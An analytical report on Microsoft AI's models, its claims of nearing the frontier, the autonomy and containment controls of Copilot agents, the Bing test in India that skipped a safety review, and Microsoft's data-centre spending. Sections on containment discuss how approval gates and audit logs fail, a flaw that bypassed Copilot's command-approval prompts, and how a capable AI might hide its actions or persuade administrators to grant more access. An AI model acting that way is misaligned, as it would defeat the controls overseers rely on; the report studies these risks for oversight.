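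On the day of the announcement, Suleyman told staff that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using a quarter of the training compute. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, adds that Microsoft made the comparison privately, using technical information it had about OpenAI's models.

At its Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft released seven more models, including MAI Code 2 for complex programming and the cheaper MAI Code 2 Flash. According to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), MAI Code 2 reaches 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 percent of the price. It reaches 96 percent of the coding quality of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5 percent of the price.

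The average cost per task was $0.309 for MAI Code 2, $0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.306 for Opus 5.5, according to *微软编程 AI 模型* (吴, 2026). But TrustList's *MAI Code 2* points out that Microsoft used a promotional price for its own model, half the normal one. At full price, MAI Code 2 would cost about 81 percent as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and 10 percent as much as Opus 5.5.

| Date | Model | Purpose | Size or training hardware | Use or price |
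|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | MAI-1-preview | General text | About 15,000 H100 chips | Planned for some Copilot text features |
| June 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1 | General reasoning | 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion active; about 8,000 GB200 chips | Private preview on Foundry |
| June 2026 | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Everyday coding | 137 billion parameters, 5 billion active | GitHub Copilot |
| October 2026 | MAI-Base-2 | Base for finished models | 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion active; 16,000 GB200 chips | Announced when pre-training ended |
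| November 2026 | MAI Code 2 | Complex coding | – | GitHub Copilot; $0.309 per test task |
| November 2026 | MAI Code 2 Flash | Everyday coding | – | GitHub Copilot, including free accounts; $0.052 per test task |

### How far behind the frontier

The best evidence on MAI-Base-2 comes from a test proposed by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that laboratories compare their models by log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. To compute it, a tester averages −ln *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction.

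Suleyman replied the same day with Microsoft's scores on OpenAI's test set. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) quotes those scores, and *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures.

| Model | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.878 |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 |
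| OpenAI model that began producing breakthroughs in mathematics | about 0.76 |

These small differences compound with every token. The last two rows differ by 0.059, which means that the better model gives a typical correct passage of 100 tokens a probability about 365 (*e*^5.9) times higher.

Microsoft's two base models are also 0.059 apart. Microsoft completed MAI-Base-1 before June 2026 and MAI-Base-2 in October, so it took at least four and a half months to make that much progress. At the same pace, it would need roughly another half year to match the OpenAI model at 0.76. By then OpenAI may well have a better model. Pachocki thinks another series of fundamental advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027.

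The comparison is fair in one important respect, because Microsoft and OpenAI use the same tokenizer and so divide text into the same tokens. But the test set consists of OpenAI's internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the models handle prose or medicine, and OpenAI has had much longer to tune its models against this test set.

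Suleyman also sounded more modest in public than he had with his staff. He told staff in October that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the GPT-5.6 base model, but said publicly in November that it was "in the same ballpark". Both claims may be true, since the tests differed, but only the public one included a number.

Log-perplexity also does not measure what a model learns after pre-training. MAI-Base-1 predicts OpenAI's code only somewhat better than GPT-4 did, yet MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft built on it, solves competition mathematics problems far beyond GPT-4's ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers log-perplexity a good candidate for tracking progress, but as only one of several measures.

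The other recent comparison is the four-benchmark coding average behind the Ignite claims. Since no score can exceed 100, a model with 96 percent of Opus 5.5's result is at most 4 points behind it, and one with 98 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's is at most 2 points behind. That suggests a delay of perhaps a few months in everyday coding. But a model can have a high average and still do poorly on one benchmark, and *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) describes a "cliff" in the results on SWE-Atlas, one of the four.

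Microsoft was also selective about which rival models it used for comparison. It compared its cybersecurity model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but its coding model with the less powerful Sol. OpenAI listed GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol a day after Ignite. Microsoft's headline coding comparisons include no Google model. TrustList found no independent test of MAI Code 2, so all its coding scores come from Microsoft.

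Microsoft is further behind in general reasoning. MAI-Thinking-1 was still the reasoning model on its website at Ignite in November. It scored below Opus 4.6 on every benchmark with results for both models in the June comparison, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, according to Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026). So Microsoft's best released reasoning model was at least nine months behind by the time of Ignite.

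In November 2025, Suleyman predicted that frontier models would take "a good year or two". Twelve months later, Microsoft had a base model near the frontier and a coding model that may be close to it, but no general product at the frontier. Microsoft is on schedule to meet his forecast, which runs to late 2027.

### Is Microsoft building domain-specific superintelligence?

Suleyman's main example of a domain-specific superintelligence is medical. As evidence, he cites MAI-DxO's score of about 85 percent, compared with about 20 percent for doctors.

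Microsoft's researchers turned 304 case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. Each began with a short description of a patient. A doctor or AI system then asked questions and ordered tests, and a separate model revealed the results from the published case. MAI-DxO made a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One listed possible diagnoses, one chose tests, one challenged the leading theory, one watched the cost and one checked for errors.

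The 21 doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI tools. They were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists. Their average score was 20 percent, though Suleyman wrote that human doctors "max out" there. A sentence or two earlier, he had put the pass rate in the low single digits even for experts.

The cases are also very different from those a clinic normally sees. The journal picks them because they are hard, and every patient has something wrong. The study therefore could not show whether MAI-DxO would alarm healthy people or order needless biopsies for patients with minor illnesses such as colds. It is good evidence that AI can reason through a hard written case, but it does not show that patients do better when their doctors use it.

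The clinical work was still at an early stage in June 2026, when Microsoft said it was developing a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic. Mayo will own the model and use it first in its own hospitals. Other organisations will get access once it has been validated.

A bigger problem with MAI-DxO as an example of domain-specific superintelligence is that the model playing the doctors in the main results was OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model that Microsoft did not build. On its own, o3 solved about 79 percent of the cases. The panel improved accuracy somewhat and, in its cheaper settings, greatly reduced the cost of tests, but most of the diagnostic skill came from o3.

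Microsoft's own flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, is also a generalist. Microsoft AI first trained three specialist models, for science and mathematics, for coding, and for helpfulness and safety. It then combined them into one, although a plan for domain-specific systems would suggest keeping them separate. The combined model is not especially good at medicine, either. It scored 35 on a test of professional health questions, compared with 38 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 43 on a test of expert medical knowledge, compared with 49.

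Some of Microsoft's models, such as those for transcription and images, are narrow and not superintelligent in the sense that worries Suleyman. MAI Cyber 2 Flash is also specialised, but it is very capable. Microsoft sells it for defending large codebases and says it beats GPT-6 Astra on one security benchmark at less than 2 percent of the cost. A specialised model like this can still be dangerous, because the skill of finding flaws in software is useful to attackers too. Cyberattack is one of the dangerous capabilities that Microsoft's safety framework tracks.

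The models Microsoft has trained so far don't support the claim that it is building domain-specific superintelligence. Microsoft has built general models, narrow tools with ordinary goals, and medical software that relied on another company's general model.

### Another racer or a cheaper supplier?

Microsoft's products strongly support the view that it mainly wants to stop paying for other companies' models. Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that by July 2026 the company had begun using MAI models for some app features that had run on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Microsoft says a version tuned for Excel matches GPT-5.4 and is up to ten times more efficient. According to The Stack, Microsoft can further improve its margins by reusing the Maia chips it designed for the OpenAI partnership.

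The coding models fit this view too. Smith's (2026) *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models* describes a bet that programmers need affordable models more often than the best ones. Microsoft says it has not yet tuned MAI Code 2 for fundamental science or very long agent tasks. One would expect a superintelligence team to want those abilities most, and a safety researcher to worry about them most. If Microsoft did nothing else, it would take business from OpenAI and Anthropic without advancing the frontier much.

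Microsoft's base model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is larger than office tasks such as tidying spreadsheets require. Its active parameters more than doubled between MAI-Base-1 and MAI-Base-2, and the number of chips doubled. At Build, Suleyman predicted that the computing power used to train frontier models would grow another thousandfold in three years, and promised a "rapid scale-up" of Microsoft's computing power within a year. He said the aim was to "push the frontier".

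Hiring also supports this view. Besides the researchers it hired from rival laboratories, the superintelligence team gained more staff from the Allen Institute for AI after Farhadi's move, according to GeekWire. Hiring from a rival moves a researcher from one competitor to another, so it may not speed up the industry much. The Allen Institute was not trying to build superintelligence, so each hire from there adds to the number of researchers who are.

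Each view seems right about a different part of the work. Microsoft sells its finished models mainly as cheaper substitutes, while its base models are catching up with the frontier. The savings also give it a commercial reason to keep training models, even if superintelligence never arrives. On balance, Microsoft was hardly racing other AI developers in August 2025, but it is increasingly doing so.

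Microsoft's technical report explains its designs, failed experiments and training methods in unusual detail. This transparency is welcome, and it may also help weaker developers catch up.

Microsoft's defenders could reply that a new competitor is welcome if its models are safer. Microsoft tested MAI-Thinking-1 with about 9,500 prompts designed to trick it into helping with something harmful, and reported that they succeeded at a low rate, similar to those for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. These results suggest that Microsoft is about as careful as Anthropic on this test, but the responsible-incumbent argument holds only if Microsoft is more careful than the developers it would displace.

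### Work that outsiders cannot see

Public releases show only the minimum a company can do, and MAI-Base-2 is an example of how much can stay hidden. Faisal reports that its pre-training finished on 15 October after 38 days. If it ran without a break, it began around 7 September. It was therefore under way on 13 September, when Nadella publicly welcomed "deliberate pacing" at the frontier, and on 14 September, when Microsoft published its draft Code of Conduct.

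This does not prove that anyone broke a promise, since Nadella seems to have been talking mainly about the pace of releases, and Microsoft may have run every check its framework requires. But few people outside the company could have known that its largest disclosed training run was in progress, let alone asked whether it should continue.

Microsoft may also have stronger models that it uses only internally, for example to help design their successors. If it abandoned one as unsafe, outsiders could easily mistake the decision for a failed experiment or a change of business plan. Reports of log-perplexity help a little because they cover base models before they become products. But Microsoft decides which models to report and when, and a score on OpenAI's source code doesn't measure whether a model would resist being switched off.

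## How much autonomy Copilot agents are given

Outsiders can learn much more about Microsoft's products than about its training runs, because customers need to know what an agent may do before they give it access to their files. In November 2025, Suleyman wrote that humanist superintelligence would have "real restrictions on autonomy". He was describing future systems, so today's agents can't break that promise, but they show what restrictions Microsoft considers acceptable in a commercial product.

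### Agents for office work

Microsoft's main agent for office workers is Copilot Cowork, which it introduced in March 2026. Cowork can resolve calendar conflicts, prepare briefs for meetings and compile research memos with citations, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Intros 'Cowork' Feature for Copilot, AI Updates* (2026). The user describes a goal, and Cowork makes a plan and works through it in the background. In one of Microsoft's launch examples, it suggests which meetings to decline or move and changes the calendar once the user approves.

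By default, Cowork works within the customer's existing permissions and compliance policies, and administrators can audit what it does. It should therefore never open a file that its user couldn't open. This still leaves the agent with broad access, because most employees can open thousands of files they never look at, and an agent can search them all in minutes. Microsoft's draft Code of Conduct recommends a stricter rule, which would give the agent only the files it needs for the task.

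That Code covers only Microsoft's own models, but Cowork can also run on Anthropic's Claude. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that Microsoft was making Claude available across GitHub Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio, the tool businesses use to build their own agents. Permissions and logs apply whichever model an agent runs on, which gives containment an advantage over alignment for a company that sells other developers' models.

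Cowork began as a preview for a limited set of customers and is now on general sale. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* also lists "computer-using agents", which became generally available in Copilot Studio in May 2026. These agents operate programs through the screen, clicking and typing as a person would. When engineers connect an agent to a program in the usual way, they choose which functions it can call, but an agent that uses the screen can potentially do anything its account allows. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) presented four more Copilot features in November, including one called Autopilot.

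Microsoft (2026) distinguishes business agents with delegated access, such as one that organises an employee's inbox, from those with their own credentials, such as one that sorts support tickets. Agents with their own credentials don't act for any particular employee, and nobody needs to watch them while they work. The customer decides what they can access and when they must ask for approval, so Microsoft's doctrine restricts them only as far as the customer chooses.

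On its January 2026 earnings call, Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, about 3 percent of its 450 million paid commercial Microsoft 365 seats. It also had 4.7 million paying GitHub Copilot subscribers. These totals have probably grown since then and include many people who only ask Copilot questions and never give it a task to carry out alone.

### GitHub's coding agent and Windows

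GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where many programmers store and share code, put its coding agent on general sale in September 2025. A programmer assigns it a task, such as fixing a bug, and it writes and tests the change in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers. When GitHub introduced the agent, it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

At its release, the agent had tight default limits. It could change only the project it was working on, and only on a branch, which is a copy of the code separate from the main version. A firewall limited its internet access. It could propose a change but not approve or merge it, so a person had to accept the work before it became part of the product, though a careless reviewer could still accept bad code.

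Microsoft was also cautious with Windows. Copilot Actions, which lets an agent work with a user's files and applications, is off by default. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the agent has an account separate from the user's and works in a contained part of the system. Microsoft says administrators can set policies for agents and inspect their actions in the event logs. The feature reached Windows Insider testers in November 2025, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). Microsoft's online Windows security guide still listed it as off by default and in preview in April 2026.

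Windows Latest (2025) reported that once a user turned on the first version of the feature, agents could read and change the user's documents, downloads, desktop, videos, pictures and music. Users could withhold those folders only by turning the whole feature off, according to *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*. After complaints, Microsoft changed the feature in December 2025 so that agents must ask for access, though the user must grant or refuse all six folders together.

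The table compares these defaults with Suleyman's phrase.

| Product | What it may do without further approval | Access by default | Is its autonomy really restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Cowork | Work through a plan in the background | Whatever its user can reach in Microsoft 365 | Partly: the user can intervene, but the access is broad |
| Business agents with their own credentials | Whatever the customer allows | Set by the customer | Only if the customer restricts it |
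| GitHub's coding agent, as released | Write and test code, then propose a change | One project, with limited internet access | Yes: a person must accept the change |
| Copilot Actions in Windows | Use applications in a separate workspace | None until the user turns it on, then six folders with consent | Yes, while it remains an optional preview |

Microsoft restricts Copilot agents most where a mistake would damage software or a private computer. It gives the most autonomy to business agents, which are most useful to customers when nobody has to supervise them.

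### The tool that manages the agents

Microsoft sells a separate product, Agent 365, for keeping track of agents. It went on general sale on 1 May 2026 at $15 a month for each person who uses or manages agents, or as part of a larger package, Microsoft 365 E7. Administrators can use it to list their agents, see what each can access, restrict which websites each contacts and block unauthorised agents. It also covers agents from other suppliers.

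In the launch announcement, Microsoft wrote that customers need the product because agents spread quickly and "often operate outside the visibility and control of the teams accountable for risk". It added that an agent with too much access can overshare data or misuse a tool within seconds. Microsoft has a commercial reason to emphasize these risks, but it also helped create the market it was describing.

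Some of the controls came later than the agents. The ability to stop a misbehaving coding agent while it runs was not due to enter preview until June 2026, and Microsoft promised the ability to start, stop or delete agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds "soon".

By 17 November 2026, organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, according to Microsoft (2026). That averages about 250,000 a day since the launch. The figure includes agents from other companies, and a registered agent may be idle or able to do very little. Still, Microsoft wrote that the scale raised new questions about who owns each agent and what risk it carries. A customer that doesn't know who owns an agent will find it hard to decide who should switch it off.

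### Three failures of the controls

Microsoft's case for its agents relies largely on approval, logs and data policies, each of which failed at least once in 2025 or early 2026.

GitHub Copilot's agent in a programmer's code editor normally asks for approval before it runs a command. In June 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a flaw to Microsoft that could let an attacker bypass those prompts and run commands on the programmer's computer. Microsoft confirmed the flaw, said it was already tracking the problem and released a fix on 12 August, about six weeks after the report.

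On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could sometimes read a file without leaving the usual entry in the audit log. A company investigating a leak might have wrongly concluded that nobody had used Copilot to open the document. Microsoft fixed the fault on 17 August. It rated the problem "important" but did not issue a public vulnerability number or plan to notify customers, on the grounds that they had nothing to install. Customers still had a reason to know, because their old logs might be incomplete.

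In January 2026, a coding error caused Copilot to summarise emails marked confidential in people's sent and draft folders, even where the customer had set a policy to prevent it. Microsoft traced reports of the fault back to 21 January and began to release a fix in early February. The company said nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That limits the harm considerably, but the customers' policies were meant to stop Copilot from processing those messages at all.

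In both cases from 2025, Microsoft took about six weeks to fix the fault after learning of it. That is respectable for ordinary software but a long time for a control that is supposed to contain a highly capable agent, which could take thousands of actions in an afternoon. None of the three cases involved an agent pursuing its own aims, but they show that the controls contain ordinary bugs and that attackers can sometimes defeat them.

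### The Bing test in India

An older process governed whether to release a model at all. Before an AI safety summit, the British government asked companies for their safety policies. In its October response, Microsoft (2023) described the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with OpenAI. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and any model that reached one had to be reviewed before its first release. Staff recorded the risks they had found and the tests they had run. Microsoft wrote that the process dated from 2021 and that the companies had used it for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

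The following June, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on governance, told Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 (Roose, 2024). He said that some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft did not have the board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

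Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The syndicated version of the article in the NZ Herald includes only that denial. After the article came out, Shaw said that further research had found that Bing ran "a small flight" (a trial on a limited group of users) "that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. He also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later.

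The main facts are well established because Microsoft confirmed them. Kokotajlo's claim that the board did nothing is less certain, because he was partly relaying what others told him, and the board may have examined the test properly before giving its late approval.

Earlier public accounts contained little sign of this. After the new Bing's launch in February 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had been testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India since late 2020. Fortune (2023) reported that an early version had disturbed an Indian user, Gupta, months before the launch. Neither account showed that the company had skipped a safety review.

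OpenAI's directors did not know about the skipped review either. *OpenAI #16* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* investigation in which an employee asked a director, Tasha McCauley, whether she had heard about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned it in hours of briefings. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's reporting, Altman also told directors that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified in May 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board. The last two episodes reflect on OpenAI more than on Microsoft, but they suggest that OpenAI's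 leaders could misreport what the reviewers had decided.

The Indian test was small, and an early GPT-4 chatbot could do little more than upset people. The case matters because the review was only a procedure, and nothing technical prevented a product team from using the model before the board had seen it. The public learned about it more than a year later, from someone who had left OpenAI. The case also counts against the assumption that Microsoft is the careful partner. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of launching the Bing chatbot when it did.

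Microsoft now reviews far more than it used to. From July 2025 to June 2026, it supported more than 450 reviews of what it calls sensitive uses, over 30 percent of them involving agents, according to its transparency report. It also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. These numbers show that Microsoft puts a lot of work into reviews. A count of the products delayed or refused would be better evidence that the reviewers can withstand commercial pressure.

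### Are these controls containment?

In the same report, Microsoft acknowledges that agents can increase the risk of losing effective control. To limit this risk, it gives each agent a verifiable identity and rules about which tools it may use. Customers can require approval for sensitive or irreversible actions, monitor records of what agents do and revoke an agent's access. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) argues that organisations must be able to intervene while a system is running, because checks before release are not enough.

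These measures count as containment because they work from outside the model. An agent without permission to make payments can't empty a bank account, however badly it behaves, unless it gets around the restriction.

Microsoft's defenders can also argue that the company learns how to build such controls by selling products that need them. Yusuf Mehdi, then a Microsoft vice president, made a similar argument in 2023: "You have to get it out and test it with people." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes him in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* and criticises this practice, contrasting it with keeping products in the laboratory until they are safe. Mehdi has a point, since researchers reported two of the three faults above after examining products that customers were already using, but those customers bore the risk until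 Microsoft repaired the faults.

The objection gets more serious as customers depend more on agents. A company that is trying out one agent can switch it off with little disruption. A company that has stopped hiring people to handle support tickets would have nobody to answer its customers if it switched its agents off. The stop control still works, but managers have a strong reason not to use it, especially when the evidence of a fault is ambiguous.

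Approval requirements can weaken in a similar way. Suppose an employee's agents request permission 40 times a day and each request takes half a minute to read properly. Reading them all would take 20 minutes a day, and nearly every request would be harmless. Many people would start to approve requests without reading them, or change the settings to receive fewer. The approval gate would remain but offer much less protection.

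On balance, the defence holds for agents with narrow access whose work someone can undo, such as GitHub's coding agent. The defence is weaker for business agents that run unattended with their own credentials. Microsoft gives customers tools to restrict those agents but leaves much of the decision to them, and it was still completing the tools after the agents went on sale. A company that believed containment had to come first would have required approval for irreversible actions by default in every product, and let customers remove that requirement only with good reason.

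### What agents reveal about superintelligence

Even a perfect record with today's agents would be little evidence that the same controls could contain a superintelligence, because routine office tasks don't test them against a system trying to get around them. The agents' permissions and logs mostly have to withstand human attackers, programming errors and models that misunderstand instructions. A far more capable system might look for flaws itself, hide what it was doing or persuade an administrator to grant it more access.

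Microsoft's products also don't show how it handles models before release. Its engineers could give an experimental model more access inside the company than any customer would get. And because these products rely heavily on Claude or an OpenAI model, good behaviour by a Copilot agent may reflect Anthropic's or OpenAI's training more than Microsoft's.

Copilot's failures are somewhat more informative than its successes. If Microsoft can't always keep a complete log of which files Copilot reads, it is hard to be confident that the company could keep one for a system trying to avoid detection. It might still succeed, because engineers could build much stricter controls for a dangerous model in a laboratory than customers would tolerate in an office.

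More direct evidence would come from having a strong model try to defeat the controls in an isolated copy of the product and publishing how often it succeeded. Such a test must also be contained, as OpenAI found when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

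## What the capital spending commits Microsoft to

Microsoft's framework allows it to pause developing a model, and Suleyman has said that the company "should stop entirely" if it can't align its AI. Both promises are easier to keep if stopping costs little. Critics doubt that it does, because Microsoft spent about $250 billion on property and equipment in its last four fiscal years, largely for data centres. They think a company with so much money in chips can't let them sit idle while researchers work out how to control the next model.

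Microsoft's finances depend on AI use continuing to grow, but much less on Microsoft training the next frontier model itself.

### How much Microsoft spends

Capital expenditure is spending on assets that last for years, here mainly data centres and chips. Microsoft's fiscal 2026 ran from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026.

| Fiscal year | Cash spent on property and equipment | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
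| 2023 | $28.1 billion | 13% |
| 2024 | $44.5 billion | 18% |
| 2025 | $64.6 billion | 23% |
| 2026 | $115.9 billion | 35% |

Executives usually give investors a broader figure that includes finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. By that measure, Microsoft spent $45.2 billion from July to September 2026, 30 percent more than a year earlier, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. On the October earnings call, chief financial officer Amy Hood said she expected spending of about $170 billion for calendar 2026, with more than $50 billion from October to December (Herrera, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, 2026).

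This guidance is down from $190 billion, but most of the reduction does not reflect spending restraint. CFO Dive traces the first $15 billion to an accounting change. Since July 2026, Microsoft has assumed that a data centre lasts 25 years instead of 15. A lease normally counts as a finance lease if it covers most of a building's useful life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 percent of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's leases now count as operating leases, which it leaves out of capital expenditure. Hood told investors that the company's planned investment had not changed.

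The remaining $5 billion probably reflects delays. Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion for the September quarter (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Hood attributed the shortfall partly to other companies delivering computing capacity late, and said demand still exceeded supply.

### Chips and buildings

Microsoft divides its capital spending into short-lived and long-lived assets. The short-lived assets, mainly processors, run Azure customers' work, Microsoft's own applications and research by its product teams, and some replace old servers and networking equipment (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). The long-lived assets are mostly data-centre sites that Microsoft expects to use for 15 years or more.

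The amounts in the last two columns below are estimates from the rounded shares that Microsoft gave.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure | Short-lived share | Short-lived assets | Long-lived assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $34.9 billion | about half | $17 billion | $17 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $41 billion | about two-thirds | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $45.2 billion | about three-quarters | $34 billion | $11 billion |

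Microsoft's quarterly spending on short-lived assets roughly doubled in a year. The fall in spending on long-lived assets is less informative because the accounting change removed some building leases from the latest figure. Microsoft is committing to far more buildings than the table shows.

### Leases that have not begun

As of 30 June 2026, Microsoft had signed leases worth $329.1 billion that had not yet started, mostly for data centres. They will begin between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033, according to Fierce Network's *Microsoft Azure crosses $100B mark as growth hits four-year high*. The total nearly equals Microsoft's revenue for fiscal 2026. It was $92.7 billion a year earlier, and Microsoft added $132.5 billion between April and June 2026.

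btw.media warns against treating the $329.1 billion as current debt or as computing capacity that customers can already use. Microsoft will pay it over many years as the buildings open. Some of the leases also depend on contractual conditions, so it may never owe the full amount, but it has not disclosed how much is conditional.

Assuming the leases last 15 years on average, they would cost about $22 billion a year, or about 14 percent of Microsoft's fiscal 2026 operating income of more than $155 billion. Microsoft could afford to pay for empty buildings for a while, but its shareholders would notice the expense.

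### What customers have promised to buy

Microsoft's customers have made large commitments too. Microsoft's commercial "remaining performance obligation", the value of contracted services it has yet to deliver, was $677 billion on 30 September 2026, up 73 percent in a year, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. Three months earlier it was $678 billion. On the July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said it expected to receive about 30 percent of the $678 billion within a year and that the contracts had an average duration of 2.3 years.

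Much of this future revenue depends on OpenAI, which agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Two of Microsoft's figures show roughly how much. The commercial total in June 2025 was $368 billion, as Microsoft reported that year. Over the following year, the part that did not come from OpenAI grew by 25 percent. Even if OpenAI had accounted for none of the original $368 billion, the rest could have grown to only $460 billion by June 2026. OpenAI must therefore have accounted for at least

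$678 billion − $460 billion = $218 billion,

or 32 percent. The true share is probably higher, because OpenAI was already a large customer in 2025. If it accounted for $50 billion of the total then, its share in June 2026 was about $280 billion, or 41 percent.

Microsoft therefore relies heavily on one customer, OpenAI, to pay for its expansion. OpenAI can keep its promise only if its revenue grows or investors keep funding it, and a long pause in AI progress could threaten both sources of money. Microsoft's newer contracts are less concentrated, since all the growth in its contracted revenue between March and June 2026 came from customers other than frontier laboratories.

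These contracts also oblige Microsoft to supply the computing that customers have ordered. If it switched off its data centres because it was worried about AI, it would have to invoke whatever exceptions the contracts contain or compensate the customers.

### Financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at $10 billion for the September quarter, which would be about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. If OpenAI had spent all $10 billion on Azure, it would have accounted for 30 percent of Azure's $33.2 billion in revenue. But some of the money was probably OpenAI's revenue-share payment, so the true proportion is likely lower.

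Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, according to Herrera, who draws on the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. The commitment is take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic owes the money regardless of how much computing it uses. The minimum averages about $6.8 billion a year, or roughly 5 percent of Azure's current annual revenue.

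Microsoft has also invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Between April and June 2026, it recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment. Its OpenAI investment added $207 million to net income in the September quarter, after reducing it by $3.1 billion a year earlier.

Microsoft wants its own models to succeed, but it can also do well if they don't. When a programmer chooses Claude over MAI Code 2, Microsoft loses a customer for its own model but may still earn money from the computers Claude runs on and from the growth of Anthropic, which it partly owns.

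Frontier laboratories still account for a fairly small part of Microsoft's business. According to the July call, nearly 90 percent of cloud revenue in fiscal 2026 came from other customers. OpenAI's share of contracted future revenue is much higher, so Microsoft will probably depend more on the laboratories as it delivers what they have ordered.

### The lock-in argument

The critics' argument that the spending commits Microsoft to the race has four steps:

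1. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so they have to earn money quickly.
2. They can earn enough only if customers keep using more AI.
3. Customers will keep using more only if models keep improving.
4. A pause in building better models therefore costs Microsoft money every month.

The claim about chips is sound. A chip may still work perfectly after five years, but customers will pay less for it once newer ones do the same work more cheaply. Microsoft said in July that its own Maia 200 chip delivers 30 percent more performance per dollar than the latest hardware already in its data centres. If improvements of that size continue, a chip's market value may fall faster than its value in the accounts.

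Microsoft reduces this risk by matching its purchases to its contracts. In October 2025, Hood said that the company buys short-lived assets to cover the length of a customer's contract, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. If a customer has agreed to pay for a chip's whole working life, Microsoft is protected even if demand for AI falls elsewhere, provided that the customer can pay. But the average contract lasts 2.3 years, less than half of a five-year chip life. That average includes ordinary software subscriptions, so contracts for AI computing may well be longer, as Anthropic's is, at more than six years.

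Microsoft also needs demand to grow. Suppose two-thirds of the $115.9 billion it spent in fiscal 2026 went on equipment that lasts five years. That equipment would have cost about $77 billion and would lose about $15 billion in value each year. If Microsoft bought the same amount every year, by the fifth year it would own five such batches, which together would lose about $77 billion in value a year. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that its AI business was earning revenue at a rate of $37 billion a year, up 123 percent. Some of the equipment serves ordinary cloud customers, so AI revenue does not have to cover its full cost. Even so, AI revenue would have to grow a lot to justify several more years of buying at this rate.

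The claim that this growth requires better models is the weakest step. Many organisations are only starting to use existing models. Herrera reports that Microsoft's paid Copilot seats rose from 20 million to 30 million in a single quarter, and NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff. Such customers could increase their use for years as they train employees and connect more systems. Cheaper models could also attract more work, and Microsoft is betting on this with its coding models.

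Better models have clearly increased demand, though. Few businesses would pay for an agent to do a long task if it usually failed partway through, as agents built on GPT-4 often did. If progress stopped now, demand would probably keep growing for some time, but perhaps not quickly enough to fill all the data centres that Microsoft has agreed to lease.

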